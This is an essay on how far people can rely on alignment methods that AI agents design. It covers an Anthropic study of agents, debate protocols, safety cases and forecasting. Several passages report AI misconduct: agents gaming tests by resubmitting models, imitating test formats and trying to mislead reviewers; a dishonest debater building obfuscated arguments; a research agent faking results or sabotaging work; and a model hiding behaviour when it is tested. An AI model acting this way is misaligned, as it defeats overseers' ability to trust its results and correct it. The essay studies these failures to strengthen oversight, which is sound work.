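Relying on reproduction and test results stops short of hand-off as long as people rerun the methods and choose the tests. The difference shrinks if AI systems also build the tests, run them and judge the answers. A person who then reads only the final score is deferring to those systems almost completely, even if nobody has decided on a hand-off.

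Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about evaluating empirical alignment research, because people have a good record of judging experimental science. But he thinks an overall safety assessment depends partly on conceptual work, which is harder to judge. Even if every method passed its tests, people would still have to make that assessment.

### Anthropic's study of August 2026

Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026) comes closest so far to putting this view into practice. They do not claim tests are enough for every kind of reliance, but they built most of the checks that someone who held the view would want.

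Claude Opus 4.8 agents were asked to fix ten alignment failures in small open models with two to seven billion parameters. Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. For each method, an agent read the literature and earlier results, proposed the method, and trained the model for about half an hour on one graphics processor. The agents were not allowed to use the test data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model. They proposed 1,601 methods in all.

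Each failure had three to five scored tests. The agents knew what these tests were and saw their scores, but never saw the questions. The score on each test was the share of the gap to perfection that the training closed:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{trained} - \text{untrained}}{1 - \text{untrained}}$$

This resembles PGR, with a perfect score in place of the measured ceiling. The overall score was the geometric mean of the shares, which is lower than the ordinary average when results are uneven. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three tests would score 40%, although the ordinary average is 57%. If it made no improvement on one of the tests, it would score zero.

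| Alignment failure | Gap closed by the best method | What was new in the held-out test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking: exploiting a stand-in for the real goal | 96% | Choices in text adventure games |
| Deception: stating what it privately knows to be false | 82% | Different incentives to deceive |
| Prompt injection: obeying instructions hidden in data | 79% | An assistant that uses tools |
| Jailbreaks: helping with disguised harmful requests | 67% | An unfamiliar family of disguises |
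| Social bias: letting a person's group shape the text | 60% | Scenes with two people and new occupations |
| Privacy violation: revealing personal information | 57% | A regulation missing from the scored tests |
| Power seeking: harmful acts for needless advantage | 41% | Unseen games from the same collection |
| Hallucination: claims that the source doesn't support | 40% | Checking summaries for consistency |
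| Concealing uncertainty: answering confidently without knowing | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy: giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | False premises and repeated pushback |

To make the methods reproducible, Chen and colleagues had the agents write a short paper about each method before training, describing the data, training objective and settings, and giving a reason to expect the method to work. The system then froze the text so that the agent could not change its explanation to fit the result. One monitor, another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, checked the code for forbidden data and shortcuts. A second monitor compared the code with the paper and rejected the method if the two differed or if the paper left out anything needed to repeat the run. Anthropic has also released the study's software, so outsiders can run the whole process.

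The frozen papers give much better evidence that a method can be reproduced than that its explanation is correct. The best deception method, for example, trained a model on pairs of passages that differed only in whether one statement, such as a claim about a country's capital, was true. The model learned to continue from the true statement and correct the false one. According to the agent's paper, this forces the model to respond to whether a statement is true, instead of learning to contradict every statement. An engineer could probably rebuild the method from this paper. But the agent gave this explanation before it had any results, and a good score does not show that the explanation is correct.

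For sycophancy, Chen and colleagues did look into why the methods worked. They reran the search while limiting what the agents could change. With ordinary fine-tuning, the best method closed 4.5% of the gap, even when the agents could construct any training data the rules allowed. Letting them also train the model to match the outputs of a frozen copy of itself raised this to 18.7%, and lifting all restrictions raised it to 26.4%. So the training objective seems to matter more than the data, although each condition had only one run.

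### How far the results carried over

The agents could not read the held-out tests, which were stored under a separate user account. On all ten failures, the method with the best score also beat the untrained model on the held-out test. For each failure, Chen and colleagues then chose the leading method that did best on the held-out test. They found that it still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and they audited it with Petri, an automated auditing tool. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models in almost every comparison. The audit was a cleaner test of these methods than the held-out test, which had helped to choose them.

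The audits also showed that a large gain on the scored tests can come with a much smaller one elsewhere. Petri scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer. In one set of audits, the best method for prompt injection reduced the score from 8.7 to 2.1. The best method for deception, which had closed 82% of the gap on its scored tests, reduced it only from 7.5 to 5.7, a little over a quarter of the way to a perfect 1. A method from the middle of the deception ranking did about as well. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of these two failures, so it remains unclear whether higher test scores stop helping.

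Another of their experiments shows the risk of relying on a single held-out test. A team of agents worked on prompt injection with one scored test instead of several. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. On two other tests that it had not been scored on, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse by 11.9% on the other. But it closed 69.4% on the study's usual held-out test for prompt injection. If that had been the only extra test, the method would have seemed to generalise very well.

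Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with people, using 30 ideas from 28 researchers. The researchers had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had up to eight hours for each idea. Their ideas covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. However, the researchers had to submit their ideas without trying them out, while the agents could test and revise theirs. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, which makes it look better than it is. Chen and colleagues therefore take the result as evidence that agents can find many promising methods for people to refine, not as a direct comparison.

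A drug trial would normally compare a new treatment with the best existing one. The study does not make the equivalent comparison, with a method that experienced researchers had developed over many rounds of testing. It therefore gives good reason to think that the agents' methods are better than doing nothing, but less reason to prefer them to careful human work.

### What the checks let through

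Chen and colleagues tested each trained model on general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions, because a fix for deception would be of little use if it left the model unable to do anything else. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents found fixes for all ten failures "without degrading capabilities".

The detailed results are less reassuring. Instruction-following scores fell on all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. The mathematics score fell by 10 points on the reward-hacking run. All these methods passed because the check rejected a method only if the confidence interval for the trained model's score lay entirely below the untrained model's. With 200 questions in the instruction test, that requires a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the check "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability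 is unchanged". In the web version of their report, they describe the methods as "largely preserving" general capability, which is closer to what they found.

Any one of these drops could be chance, but it would be surprising if all ten were. If training made no difference, a score would be about as likely to rise as to fall, and all ten runs would show a fall only about one time in a thousand. The real odds are less extreme, because the runs used the same questions and some shared a starting model. Even so, the methods most likely made the models somewhat worse at following instructions.

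A method passes this check unless there is strong evidence that it did damage, so a small, noisy test makes passing easier. Medical researchers who want to show that a new drug is no worse than an old one use a non-inferiority trial. They decide in advance how large a loss they could accept, then must show that the real loss is smaller. Developers could hold alignment methods to the same standard, though they would need many more than 200 questions to rule out a loss of a few points.

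Other checks in the study worked well, but only because people had foreseen the problems they tested for. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues had twelve agents spend a week training a model with 32 billion parameters to improve on ten kinds of harm at once. The best method that passed every check scored 21.6 on a scale where 100 is perfect. Another method scored 48.0, but it made the model refuse harmless requests more often, and a check for such refusals rejected it. Without that check, the agents' top result would have been a less helpful model that looked more than twice as safe.

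Cheating was rarer than the April study might have suggested. A monitor read the record of every attempt, including the agents' written reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed the suspicious ones. They identified 39 cases of cheating, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In others, agents had imitated the format of a test in their training data or tried to mislead the reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported result. But the 2.4% includes only cheating that Claude models noticed in other Claude models, and Chen and colleagues say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

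Claude models did much of the checking throughout the study. They approved the code, and in the main audits Claude Sonnet 4.6 both invented the scenarios and judged the answers. People chose the tests and read about 25 questions and 25 answers from each test before including it. This human contribution may be the most important one, but the study's reliability still depends heavily on whether Claude models share blind spots.

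### A weaker model trains a stronger one

The last experiment comes closest to using an AI-designed method on a successor. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but could not change the training method. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best closed 65% of the safety gap, using about 2,400 examples made from simple templates and public datasets. Anthropic's full alignment training, used for the released Opus 4.8, closed 72%.

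This result is impressive for so little data, but it is weaker evidence than the results on the small models. In the main study, the agents had not optimised for the Petri audit. Here Sonnet 5 was optimising for a Petri audit from the start, and the 65% is its best score on that audit. The experiment also measured only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, whereas Anthropic's full training must address many others. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a model meant for public release might well go through.

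Someone who thinks that reproduction and test results are enough should therefore not rely on this method yet. They would want another team to repeat the training and then audit the model on failures and scenarios that played no part in choosing the data. They would also want the audit repeated after further training. People could do all this without knowing why the 2,400 examples worked, but they would have to decide which failures are worth testing for.

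## The view that following the top-level argument is enough

A test result justifies relying on a method only as part of an argument. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic's agents found a training method that made small models less deceptive. To justify using it on a large commercial model, a developer would also have to claim that the effect carries over to larger models, that the tests cover the kinds of deception that matter, and that the training does no serious harm elsewhere. On the view that following the top-level argument is enough, the people who decide must understand how these claims support the conclusion, but they can leave checking the claims themselves, the lemmas, to whoever or whatever is best placed to do it.

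The view allows plenty of testing, since a held-out test is one way to check a lemma, but it also requires someone to understand what the tests are for. The writers who come closest to defending the view were discussing ordinary expertise, mathematical proof or AI systems in general, so applying their arguments to AI-designed alignment methods is an inference.

### Trusting what others have checked

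The philosopher John Hardwig observed that he believed many things for which he had no evidence. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* (Almassi, 2007) recounts that he could imagine collecting the evidence for some of them, but the world was too large, and his time and intellect too limited, for him to do so. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) argues that relying on experts in this way is rational, even though Hardwig thought that laypeople rely on them blindly. If he is right, a rule that people must understand everything they rely on would forbid most of science and engineering, including the alignment methods that people design.

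Weber and Mejia-Ramos found that mathematicians also rely on colleagues who have read a proof. The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, has a rule for proofs that depend on a computer. Referees check the human part, which reduces the problem to one a computer can handle, as they would any other proof, but they might not check the computer's part line by line.

The best-known case is the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Appel and Haken's 1976 proof needed a computer to check nearly 2,000 configurations, but humans devised the strategy and reduced the problem to those cases, as the mathematician Alexander Gamburd (2026) recounts in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*. Haken later said that the computer could print the full proof on perhaps 30,000 pages, and asked who wanted to see it.

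A reader can follow this proof without examining the configurations. She needs to see why the theorem is true if all the configurations pass, and to have a reason to trust the program. Other people can give her that reason by writing a second program, or by running every step through a proof checker, as a project did in 2014 for Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres.

However, the lemmas left to the computer were unusually easy to delegate, because people had stated each one exactly and checking them was tedious rather than deep. "The tests cover the kinds of deception that matter" is a much vaguer claim, and checking it takes judgement. Gamburd also stresses that somebody still understood why these theorems were true, and he fears that this will change as AI systems write proofs like the one about the Navier–Stokes equations that OpenAI announced in September 2026.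 Hardwig's layperson can at least suppose that some expert has understood the evidence, but a lemma in an AI-designed method may have been examined only by another AI system.

### How strong the lemmas have to be

Someone with a top-level grasp can work out how reliable the lemmas need to be without checking any of them. Suppose that an argument rests on twenty lemmas, that it needs all of them, and that each is 99% likely to be true. If they are independent, the chance that all twenty hold is

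$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$$

If an argument depends on 20 lemmas, each with an independent 99% chance of being true, there is an 18% chance that at least one is false. For the whole argument to reach 99%, each lemma would have to be about 99.95% likely to be true. A false lemma does not make the model unsafe, but it means the argument no longer gives a reason to think the model is safe.

The lemmas may well not be independent. The chance that all twenty hold would be 99% if they were either all true or all false, and 80% if no two could be false at once. Independence is therefore close to the worst case for an argument that needs every lemma, so people who assume it will rarely be much too optimistic.

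The harder problem is justifying the 99%. An AI agent may have written the lemma and estimated its probability, and a person who follows only the top-level argument would take both on trust. For the view to hold, there must be a way to check lemmas that works even when there are too many for people to read or each is too difficult for them to understand.

### Two systems argue and a person judges

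*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method in which two AI systems receive a question and take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge then decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that each system will expose the other's mistakes to win.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate the process with software. One system writes a large change to a program, and the other reviews it:

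1. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
2. The author traces through the function step by step to show that the value is right.
3. The reviewer disputes a single step, which calls a function from a software library.
4. The author cites the library's documentation.
5. The reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version of the library.

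The judge can settle this by looking up the version, without having read the change to the program.

A debate about the invented cure for flattery might follow the same pattern. The agent claims that its training stopped the model from flattering users. Its opponent replies that the grader misses answers that give in to a mistaken user. The agent cites the grader's accuracy. The opponent then points to message 312, in which the user insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the model agrees, and the grader passes the answer. Anyone can judge who is right by reading that message.

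Debate is attractive because it narrows an argument down quickly. If each round cuts the disputed part in half, two debaters can get from a million steps to one in twenty rounds. The judge then needs to check only that step, provided the honest debater knows which half to pursue in every round. In the original theory, a judge with limited time could settle a very large class of problems by watching debaters with unlimited computing power.

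*Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about debate research involving Anthropic, says that whenever people rely on an answer, the debate should end in a context where "the human fully understood why that answer is correct". A judge who has read message 312 understands why the agent lost. When the agent wins, however, she has confirmed only one step, and she believes the others because she expects that a capable opponent would have attacked any weak one.

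Her confidence therefore depends on a second argument, about why debate exposes mistakes. People using debate would most need to follow this second argument, and it has a serious gap.

### Flaws that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano report on debates they ran with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, which they call the obfuscated-arguments problem. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but the argument for it rests on a great many plausible lemmas, only a few of which are wrong, and neither debater knows which.

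Their simplest example comes from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a number with 617 digits, and mathematicians know that it is the product of smaller numbers, though nobody has published the factors. It is possible to know this because there are quick tests for whether a number is prime that do not involve finding a factor. One such test uses the fact that if an odd number n is prime, then dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by n leaves a remainder of 1. For n = 15,

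$$2^{14} = 16{,}384 = 15 \times 1{,}092 + 4$$

The remainder is 4, so 15 is not prime, and the calculation never mentions 3 or 5.

Suppose a dishonest debater wants to argue that RSA-2048 is prime. It divides the range in which the smaller factor must lie into a hundred intervals and claims that each one contains no factor. Ninety-nine of these claims are true. The honest debater knows that one is false, but it can't say which without making progress on factoring the number, which it is unable to do. If it challenges an interval at random, it will probably lose. The dishonest debater can also split the challenged interval into a hundred more and repeat the argument.

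Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool anyone for long, because the honest debater could explain to the judge that factoring a number is far harder than testing whether it is prime. They worried more about their physics debates, which included problems about an iceberg and a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had studied, and the arguments didn't look suspicious.

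In the general recipe they describe, the debater starts with an answer to defend. It looks for a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right but has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. It argues that this claim holds and supports the answer, then looks for another. After many repetitions, either the answer is right or the debater has collected enough false premises to defend a wrong one, without needing to know which premises are false.

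A judge can't pick out such arguments by their length or their dependence on every step, because honest arguments can be just as long and fragile. Barnes and Christiano began to write out two honest arguments, and each already had around thirty claims when less than half of its tree was filled in. To favour the honest side on the final claims, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect. The honest debater can object that a dishonest argument must contain a mistake somewhere, but the dishonest debater can say the same of an honest argument.

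When neither debater knows where the flaw is, debate finds it no more reliably than random spot checks would. In an argument with a million steps and one mistake, a single check has a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people may be able to trust an argument only if it is small enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough to hold up despite a few flaws.

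A system could instead write out its whole argument in terms that people can judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to documenting a program so thoroughly that the documentation already answers every plausible criticism. This may be impossible for hard questions. The technical post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version people can judge may be too long for the AI system to produce, even when the version the system can judge for itself is short.

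An AI agent's best reason for trusting an alignment method may not be an argument. Barnes and Christiano distinguish reasoning in steps from learning by generalising over many examples. They suspect that human experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they could write an argument that deserves the same confidence and is clear to a layperson at every step. An agent that has watched thousands of training runs may be in the same position. If people demand a clear top-level argument, the agent can write one, but it may have little to do with why the agent expects the method to work.

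### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a debate in which the critic does not have to find the flaw. A prover, Alice, breaks a claim into smaller claims. An estimator, Bob, only has to say how likely each one is. The debate then runs as follows:

1. Alice gives an answer, and Bob estimates how likely the claim is to be true. Alice gets a small reward if her answer matches a random draw from Bob's estimate, so it pays her to give answers that a well-informed Bob would believe.
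2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. If these imply a different probability for the original claim, and Alice correctly predicted the direction, she gains points and he loses them. If she predicted the wrong direction, she loses points.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat the process with that.
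5. At the bottom, a human judges a claim small enough to check, and the judgement replaces Bob's next estimate in the scoring.

In the example of the hundred intervals, Bob says that each interval is 99% likely to contain no factor, but that exactly one of them contains a factor. These statements are consistent, and they imply that Alice's conclusion is certainly false. To win points, Alice has to pick an interval for which Bob's 99% is badly wrong. Since she doesn't know where the factor is either, she will probably pick an empty one, where Bob was off by only one percentage point. Bob therefore only has to be honest about not knowing where the factor is, whereas the older kind of debate required him to find it.

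Suppose Alice is honest, and Bob dishonestly gives her true claim a probability of 20%. If he gives high probabilities to her subclaims, they contradict the 20%, and he loses points. If he gives a low probability to one of them, she can choose that one and continue through its own subclaims until the human judge finds that she was right. The points at stake grow with every round, so Bob loses more when he is caught at the end than he could have gained in earlier rounds.

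This works only if Alice's argument is stable. A stable argument is one in which small doubts about the lemmas cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each lemma has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the condition is

$$P(\text{conclusion changes}) \leq \rho \times \varepsilon$$

The number ρ (rho) measures how delicate the argument is, and a low value is better. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of drug studies, two-thirds of which found that the drug works. To overturn that majority, a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. So if each favourable study has a one in four chance of being wrong, the conclusion could, at worst, be certain to change, and ρ is 4.

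The argument with twenty necessary lemmas is much less stable. If each lemma has a 1% chance of being false, and no two can be false together, the conclusion has a 20% chance of losing its support, so ρ is 20. When lemmas rest on further lemmas, the number of debates needed to get a useful training signal is roughly ρ raised to the power of the number of layers. With three layers, that is about 64 debates for arguments like the drug review and 8,000 for arguments with twenty necessary lemmas. A short chain can be stable enough, since the flattery argument, with four necessary lemmas, has a ρ of 4, the same as the drug review's.

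When Alice has no stable argument, she loses on average even if she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, since debate offers no way to tell a correct but delicate argument from an obfuscated one. But it limits what debate can be used for. Mathematical proofs are delicate in this way, so the researchers suggest giving them to a proof checker and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

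The guarantee has other limits. It holds only on average, so the judge can still get individual questions wrong. The computing power that the proof allows Bob grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim in a step, so Alice can split a claim into only a few parts at a time. The theorem is also about idealised players, so it doesn't establish whether real language models would learn to play this way.

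### A safety case built on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines the whole safety case a developer could make if it relied on debate. A safety case sets out the reasoning and evidence that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. This one is about an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results.

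The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, and it works for perhaps twelve hours, replacing one or two weeks of human labour. It then sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre. The developers train the agent through debate beforehand and continue while it works. The case has four main claims.

| Claim | Planned support | Main gap |
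|---|---|---|
| The agent has learned to play the debate game well | A proof that good players can exist with realistic computing power, and signs that further training no longer helps | The agent may have avoided trying some strategies so that training could not reinforce them |
| An agent that plays well gives mostly correct answers | A proof about the debate game, and trials of human judges | Arguments about AI research may not be stable, and judges may share biases |
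| Its error rate stays low while it works | Continued training on debates about its real work | Continued training corrects errors only after they happen |
| A low error rate is enough for safety | Isolation, regular resets, and repeated debates about each paper | Subtle sabotage may build up over many runs |

This argument is a good example for the view because a reader can take it in within a few minutes. Buhl and colleagues list the findings that would undermine each claim, and they leave the space for evidence blank where they have none yet, as with stability. They describe as "mostly a hunch" their belief that the main thing that could go wrong in training is the model avoiding strategies. A manager with no training in the theory of debate could see from this where the case is weakest and which specialists to consult. Buhl and colleagues themselves write that the argument "is not strong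 with current techniques".

They also describe a failure that someone checking lemmas one at a time would miss, in which a debater could use the same word in different senses in different subclaims. In the flattery case, one specialist might confirm that the grader recognises flattery, taking the word to mean compliments, while another confirms that users complain about flattery, taking it to mean giving in to their mistakes. Both are right, but the conclusion does not follow. Some forms of debate guard against this by letting a debater question a copy of its opponent about what it meant earlier, but prover-estimator debate does not. A person who reads the whole top level might catch the change of meaning if she asks each specialist exactly what they checked.

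Other mistakes can be found only by people who understand the details. The second claim requires a proof about the debate game, and Buhl and colleagues had in mind prover-estimator debate, which was then unpublished. An early preprint of the paper on prover-estimator debate had an error in its main theorem. Its definition of stability used conditional probabilities (how likely each subclaim is given the others) instead of the overall probability of each subclaim. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who co-wrote the corrected version, found and fixed the error. The new theorem still supports the same broad claim, but a manager who had read only that there was a proof could not have known that the proof was wrong.

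The experimental evidence is mixed too. When Buhl and colleagues wrote, debate had made judges more accurate in studies where the debaters had information the judges lacked, such as a text the judges couldn't read. The benefit had not carried over to studies where the judges had as much information as the debaters, or nearly as much. Judging an alignment method may be more like the second kind, if the judges can read all the data but struggle to interpret it.

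The fourth claim makes the case depend on how heavily people rely on the agent. If the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run with an error rate of 1%, people should expect about ten bad actions, and Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about each. Ten would be tolerable if effective sabotage took fifty, but if it took only one, both the argument and the plan to correct mistakes by further training would fail. They accept that the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably not fit their low-stakes setting, but they hope that early, carefully contained systems will, and that those could do essential alignment research.

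However, the risk also depends on how people use the research. A paper describing an alignment method does little harm until someone acts on it. If a developer uses the method to train a successor model, one convincing false result could be enough to cause harm. Running the agent that did the research in an isolated data centre does not make the developer's decision any safer.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects more broadly that alignment researchers have borrowed the name "safety case" but tend to use safety cases to justify a system after its development. In industries with long experience of safety cases, engineers use them throughout a system's life to work out how to reduce hazards. The objection is only partly fair to Buhl and colleagues, whose case depends on continued training during use. It is still a good warning for anyone who reads only the top level, because a developer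 who writes the argument after building the system can choose whichever lemmas happen to hold.

### Ten studies and one assumption

Most of the arguments so far depend on every one of their lemmas. An overall safety assessment usually also collects several studies that support the same conclusion, in the hope that they make up for one another's weaknesses. How well this works depends on what the studies have in common.

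Suppose that a safe model passes a study with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.3, and that before any studies the two are equally likely. Each pass makes safety three times as likely relative to danger. If the studies are independent, ten passes give odds of

$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.3}\right)^{10} = 3^{10} = 59{,}049 \text{ to } 1$$

The chance that the model is unsafe is then 1 in 59,050, which most people would find very reassuring.

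Now suppose that all ten studies assume that the model can't tell when researchers are testing it, and that this has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, an unsafe model behaves well in the studies and passes each one with probability 0.9, just as a safe model does. The probability that an unsafe model passes all ten is

$$0.9 \times 0.3^{10} + 0.1 \times 0.9^{10} \approx 0.035$$

A safe model passes all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.349. The chance that the model is unsafe is therefore 0.035 / (0.349 + 0.035), or about 1 in 11. That is more than 5,000 times as high as before, even though the results are the same and nobody made a mistake in any of the studies.

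Ten more studies of the same kind would barely change this figure. The chance is about 9.4% after the first five passes and 9.1% after ten, and no number of further passes could bring it below 1 in 11. If the model also passed a single study that did not depend on the assumption, the chance would fall to about 1 in 31. Research that reduced the doubt about the assumption from 10% to 1% would bring the chance down to about 1 in 100.

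Correlation between errors thus has opposite effects in the two kinds of argument. An argument that needs every lemma is more likely to hold if the lemmas tend to fail together, because there are then fewer separate ways for it to go wrong. But when several studies are meant to back one another up, correlation weakens the argument, since an error in one study is likely to be shared by the others. A reader who follows only the top-level argument has to recognize which kind she is looking at, and most safety assessments will contain both.

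Bowkis and colleagues expect correlated evidence to be a particular problem when AI agents do the research. Copies of one model share their training and so tend to make the same mistakes, human reviewers share biases, and whole lines of research can depend on one theory of how AI agents behave. Some of these connections are easy to see, as when two papers use the same technique. Others stay hidden even if someone compares the studies two at a time. For example, three studies could each have a 50% chance of being flawed, with any two of them independent, and all three could still be flawed a quarter of the time. If the three were fully independent, that would happen only an eighth of the time.

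The connections between studies can also change. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every study that assumed it couldn't will fail together. An assessment that was reasonable for one model may then be badly overconfident for its successor, even though the top-level argument hasn't changed.

Debate does not yet solve this, according to Bowkis and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original debate proposal. In most versions, the debaters split a claim into parts that together imply it, and recombining the parts is simple. In a safety assessment, each part is a probability, and the difficulty is combining them. Prover-estimator debate seems to partly address this, because Bob can say that several subclaims would probably fail together. But it still assumes that every subclaim has a correct answer, which a human judge could eventually confirm. Experts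 may not be able to agree on a correct answer to some questions, such as how much an experiment tells us about whether the next model is scheming.

Relying on fewer studies would make the connections simpler, but if an agent chooses them, people have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that agents could instead run a few new studies designed to capture the findings of a large body of research. These studies would be scored on how well another agent could predict the original conclusions from them. People could then read all the new studies, but a mistake that ran through the original research might well be repeated in them.

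Safety engineers use a more established technique. They draw the evidence as a network and mark which pieces depend on which. To do this, someone has to know what each study assumes, which means understanding the argument one level below the top. In the flattery case, two of the manager's four lemmas depend on the same grader, which chose the training data and produced the 8%. If the grader recognises only compliments, both lemmas fail, although all four look separate on the page. She could discover this by asking the engineer which of the company's results depend on the grader, without learning how it works.

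## The view that people must be able to predict when the method fails

On this view, people should rely on a method only if they can predict when it will fail. A manager who has traced every lemma to its evidence still has to decide where to use the method. Suppose an AI-designed method stops a model from flattering users in short conversations but wears off in long ones. If the company knows this before users discover the problem, it can release the model for short tasks, monitor long conversations, or hold the model back. The prediction can come from a theory, experience or a statistical rule. Doctors who prescribe lithium roughly meet this standard, even though they can't explain how the drug works.

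Forecasts are also harder to fake than explanations. If a reviewer must write down which of ten new settings a method will fail in, and someone then tests it in all ten, an AI agent's fluent explanation of the method is useful only if it helps the reviewer predict correctly.

The ten forecasts are a sample of a person's ability to foresee failures. That ability matters for the settings nobody will ever test, which are nearly all of them for a model with millions of users. Someone who thinks test results are enough may object that running the method in the ten settings makes the forecasts unnecessary, but this gives the answer only for those ten.

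People can predict when a method will fail without being able to explain why correctly. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models on simple artificial tasks that more than one rule could solve. The rules gave the same answers on familiar data but different answers on unfamiliar data. By looking at which parts of the input each model attended to, they successfully predicted which rule it would follow on the unfamiliar data. But when they disabled parts of the models, they found that these attention patterns didn't necessarily help the model follow the predicted rule, and could even work against it.

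### Forecasting a second set of tests

Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, proposes a way to measure this ability, which he calls a prediction evaluation. His main example is a regulator that must approve high-risk models before their release:

1. The developer submits a model and the results of its own tests.
2. The regulator builds a second set of tests, with the same kind of task but more varied inputs.
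3. The regulator describes the new tests in detail but prevents the developer from running them.
4. The developer predicts, for each test, whether the model will succeed.
5. Someone runs the tests, and the regulator compares the results with the predictions.

A developer whose predictions are little better than chance probably doesn't understand how its test results generalise. The regulator might then ask for more testing, require closer monitoring after release, or refuse approval until the predictions improve.

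Chan was writing about models in general, but the procedure suits AI-designed methods well. In Anthropic's April 2026 study, researchers could have looked at the scores on the chat task and then written down what they expected on mathematics and code. A good forecaster might have identified the method that later improved performance on mathematics but harmed it on code. Researchers would have to exclude the agent that designed the method, because people could otherwise pass off its forecasts as their own.

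Chan is unsure whether prediction evaluations are worth the effort. If nearly everyone predicts badly, the scores won't distinguish a careful developer from a careless one. It is also unclear how good a forecast has to be, so he suggests comparing the developer's forecasts with those of a control group that knows only basic facts about the model, such as its size. Overestimating a model's safety is worse than underestimating it, because the developer may release something harmful. But if the regulator penalises only that mistake, developers will learn to predict danger everywhere. To prevent this, Chan suggests judging the reasoning behind the forecasts as well, or penalising developers who consistently overestimate the danger.

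### Scoring the forecasts

Yes-or-no predictions are easy to collect, but they can make a forecaster look more skilled than they are. If a method fails in three of ten settings, someone who predicts that it will work in all of them is right seven times out of ten. That looks better than chance, even though they predicted none of the failures.

Probabilities give a fairer test. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the forecasts and what happened:

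$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Here N is the number of settings, p is the forecast probability of failure in each setting, and y is 1 if the method failed there and 0 if it worked. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

| Forecast | Total from the three failures | Total from the seven successes | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
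| 30% everywhere | 3 × 0.7² = 1.47 | 7 × 0.3² = 0.63 | 0.21 |
| 90% for the three that fail, 10% for the rest | 3 × 0.1² = 0.03 | 7 × 0.1² = 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 100% for three settings, one of them wrong, and 0% for the rest | 1 × 1² = 1 | 1 × 1² = 1 | 0.20 |

The first two forecasters know how often the method fails, but only the second knows in which settings. She is unlikely to have succeeded by luck, because there are 120 ways to choose three settings from ten. The third forecaster found two of the three failures but was so confident in his predictions that he scored hardly better than someone who knew only the average failure rate.

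Knowing where a method fails can decide whether it is worth using. Suppose the company gains one unit from each setting where the method works and loses five from each where it fails. Someone who can say only that the method has a 30% chance of failing should expect to lose 0.8 units in every setting (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5) and should not use it. The second forecaster expects to gain 0.4 units in each of the seven settings where she puts the chance of failure at 10%. She uses the method in those seven, it works in all of them, and the company gains seven units.

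With higher stakes, even her forecasts would not be good enough. If a failure did a hundred units of harm, she would need the chance of failure to be below about 1% before using the method, and her 10% is far too high. It would also take much longer to show that she could be trusted. To establish with 95% confidence that failures happen less than 1% of the time in the settings she calls safe, someone would have to test about 300 of them and see no failures. It is feasible to test 300 answers from a chat model, but not to train 300 successor models to check a forecast about successors.

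### A ban on models that nobody can predict

Chan would use forecasts to decide how far to trust a developer. In 2023 another alignment researcher proposed a much stricter rule that would ban powerful models whose outputs their developers can't predict.

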